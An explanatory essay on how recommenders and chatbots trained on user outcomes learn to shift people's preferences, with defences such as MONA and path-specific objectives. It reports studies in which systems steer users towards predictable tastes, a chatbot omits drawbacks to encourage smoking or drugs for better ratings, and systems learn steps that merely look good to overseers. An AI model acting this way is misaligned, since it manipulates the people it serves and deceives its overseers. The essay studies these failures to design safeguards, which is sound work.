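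In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users who were more predictable, and so easier to engage, when they had certain tastes. A recommender trained for long-term engagement moved users towards those tastes. It scored 7.49 for engagement, compared with 5.71 for one that optimised only one step ahead. But judged by the tastes users had at the start, the long-term recommender scored −0.08 and the one-step recommender scored 1.99.

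Language models can learn to influence people in this way too. In one of Williams and colleagues' settings, simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and later gave the chatbot better ratings. With training, the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The researchers admit this setup is unrealistic, but it shows that a model can learn to change what someone does in order to get a better rating afterwards.

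### Is it safer to look one step ahead?

On this view, item scores are safer because they are narrow. A recommender that maximises only this week's satisfaction treats the user's expectation as fixed, so it always shows posts of quality 8. Later answers don't count towards its score, so lowering expectations would not raise that score.

But systems that optimise only for short-term outcomes can change people too. Clickbait can raise engagement at first but erode trust over time, and Carroll and colleagues note that this was one reason YouTube explored optimising for longer-term outcomes. Williams and colleagues trained a therapy chatbot that sent only one reply per conversation, and it still learned to encourage drug use. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of time horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

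*MONA* (2025) proposes a compromise in which the system optimises one step at a time, but the reward for each step includes an overseer's estimate of that step's future effects. For a feed, the overseer might be a clinician who judges in advance that a twentieth dieting video would be bad for a teenager. The system never earns reward from what the teenager later says, so training gives it no incentive to influence her answers.

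The drawback is that the overseer has to predict the harm, and people started measuring outcomes because that is hard to do. The system can also learn to choose steps that merely look good to the overseer, although that should be easier to spot than a plan spread over months.

### Choosing by outcomes without training on them

Another reply is that companies should use outcomes only to decide which version of a ranking system to release. Comparing two finished versions in a trial doesn't train either one to manipulate people.

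Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) give reason to doubt this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They tested systems in a simple game where cooperating loses half a point now but adds a full point in the next round. Cooperating stands for giving up something now to change the user in a way that benefits the system later. Systems that learned only from the current round almost never cooperated, as intended.

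The researchers then trained many such systems side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The systems often came to cooperate, although each still learned only from the current round, because those that happened to cooperate scored better and were copied. In a simulated news recommender, the same kind of selection made users' interests change faster and further.

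Moving the systems between groups of users, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the game but not in the recommender.

How much this matters depends on how strongly a company selects for satisfaction. Suppose it tests 100 rankings that vary in their true benefit to users and, independently and to the same degree, in how much they lower users' expectations. Satisfaction reflects the sum of the two. On average, the ranking with the highest satisfaction will be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean on both. If the company instead rejects every ranking with below-average satisfaction and chooses among the rest on other grounds, both figures fall to about 0.56.

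Using outcomes as a veto is therefore safer than always picking the winner, but it gives up some of the benefit. Choosing between versions should still be less dangerous than training on outcomes, because a few hand-built rankings probably don't differ much in how they manipulate people, while training can find methods that no engineer thought of. This difference in risk shrinks as companies automate the search for better versions. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users already run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year.

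### Blocking the route through the person's mind

A company could also let a system improve the outcome in some ways but not in others. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a robot hurrying to an ice cream before it melts. Someone is standing on the shortest path, next to a river, and an ordinary reward gives the robot an incentive to push them in.

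The researchers mark the person's position as "delicate", meaning hard to write a reward for and easy to abuse. They then calculate the reward for each action as if the person had stayed where they were. The robot gains nothing by pushing them, so it takes the long way round. But if the person falls in by accident, the robot will use the free path.

In the satisfaction example, expectation would be delicate. If the calculation holds it at 8, the rigged feed's first three answers count as 1 each and its last counts as 5 + 8 − 8 = 5, the same as for the steady feed, so there is no longer an incentive to lower expectations.

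Farquhar and colleagues tried the method in a simulated recommender, where it slowed the change in users' preferences without making recommendations meaningfully less accurate. Preferences still changed because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive to change people therefore protects them only if the changes that still occur as side effects are unlikely to harm them.

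The method also needs an estimate of how the person would have developed otherwise, which experiments generally can't provide for effects over many steps. Carroll and colleagues' own remedy has a similar problem. It penalises a recommender for moving users away from their original tastes or from those they would have developed with random recommendations.

The penalty worked in the simulation but reduced engagement by about 30%. However, an unpenalised recommender trained on a learned model of users scored 7.17 on a combined measure when that same model was used to evaluate it, while its true score was 3.36. The model still ranked it below the penalised recommender.

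Harms such as loneliness or dependence pose a deeper difficulty because the outcome is itself a state of mind. If a company barred the system from influencing the user's mind at all, the system could no longer make anyone less lonely. The company would instead have to separate the person's loneliness from the standard by which they judge it, and no survey question does this cleanly.

### Six thousand posts and one answer

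If someone sees 200 posts a day for a month and then answers one question, the company has a single number about 6,000 posts and can't tell from it which posts caused any harm. A randomised trial can still show which of two whole rankings leaves people better off.

Even then, the effect takes a long time to measure. Participants in the workshop said that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a one-week trial will show about 15% of the final effect. Companies often keep changing the product during longer trials, so the result may reflect a mixture of versions.

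Outcome data are also sensitive. To learn what affects whom, a company has to store people's answers about depression next to a record of what they watched. Surveying a small random sample and analysing only group averages would limit how much personal information is exposed. Outside researchers, by contrast, have too little data, because companies hold most of the conversations and have privacy and commercial reasons not to share them.

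These drawbacks are a reason to combine item limits, which act on severe content immediately, with caps on repetition and a slower trial that checks whether the whole set of rules leaves people better off. The check is worthwhile because, in the trial that hid toxic posts, only the questionnaires revealed the harm.

The combination can still miss harm to a few people. If a policy makes one user in 50 worse off by half a standard deviation, the average changes by only 0.01 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 160,000 people in each group to detect that change reliably. If the company could recruit only the vulnerable users, 64 per group would be enough, but it would need to know who they are. If the company keeps adjusting the item limits until the survey results look good, it is optimising the survey again.

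### Whose judgement counts?

All this assumes that someone has decided what it means to fare well. In the workshop's standard example of a long-term outcome, companies wanted to predict how many people would use the product each day six months later. Someone who uses a chatbot every day because they have become dependent on it would count as a success by that measure.

Asking users what they want is not enough if the system can change their views. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who doesn't want his assistant to show him conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe them. The first one scores −100 by his current values, but it makes him a believer, and each later one scores 100. By the third step the total is positive, so a system that maximises the sum of his reactions, each scored by his values at the time, will convert him.

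They compare eight objectives that differ in whose judgement counts, and find a flaw in each. Five of them show the range:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at the start | Holds people to views they might have outgrown |
| The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to being changed |
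| The person as they would have been without the system | Gives no credit for helping people change for the better |
| Every version of the person | May leave doing nothing as the only option |

The last objective protects Bob, but it could also prevent a therapist's chatbot from challenging a patient who doesn't yet want to change. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

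A regulator could use a clinical measure, such as symptoms of anxiety, instead of relying on users' opinions. But someone who follows a war closely may accept more anxiety to stay informed. A company could also let users set limits in advance and decide how hard those limits should be to lift. For example, Alice could ask her assistant to refuse fast food orders for three months and then check whether she still agrees. This leaves the decision with her, but it only protects her from harms she can foresee.
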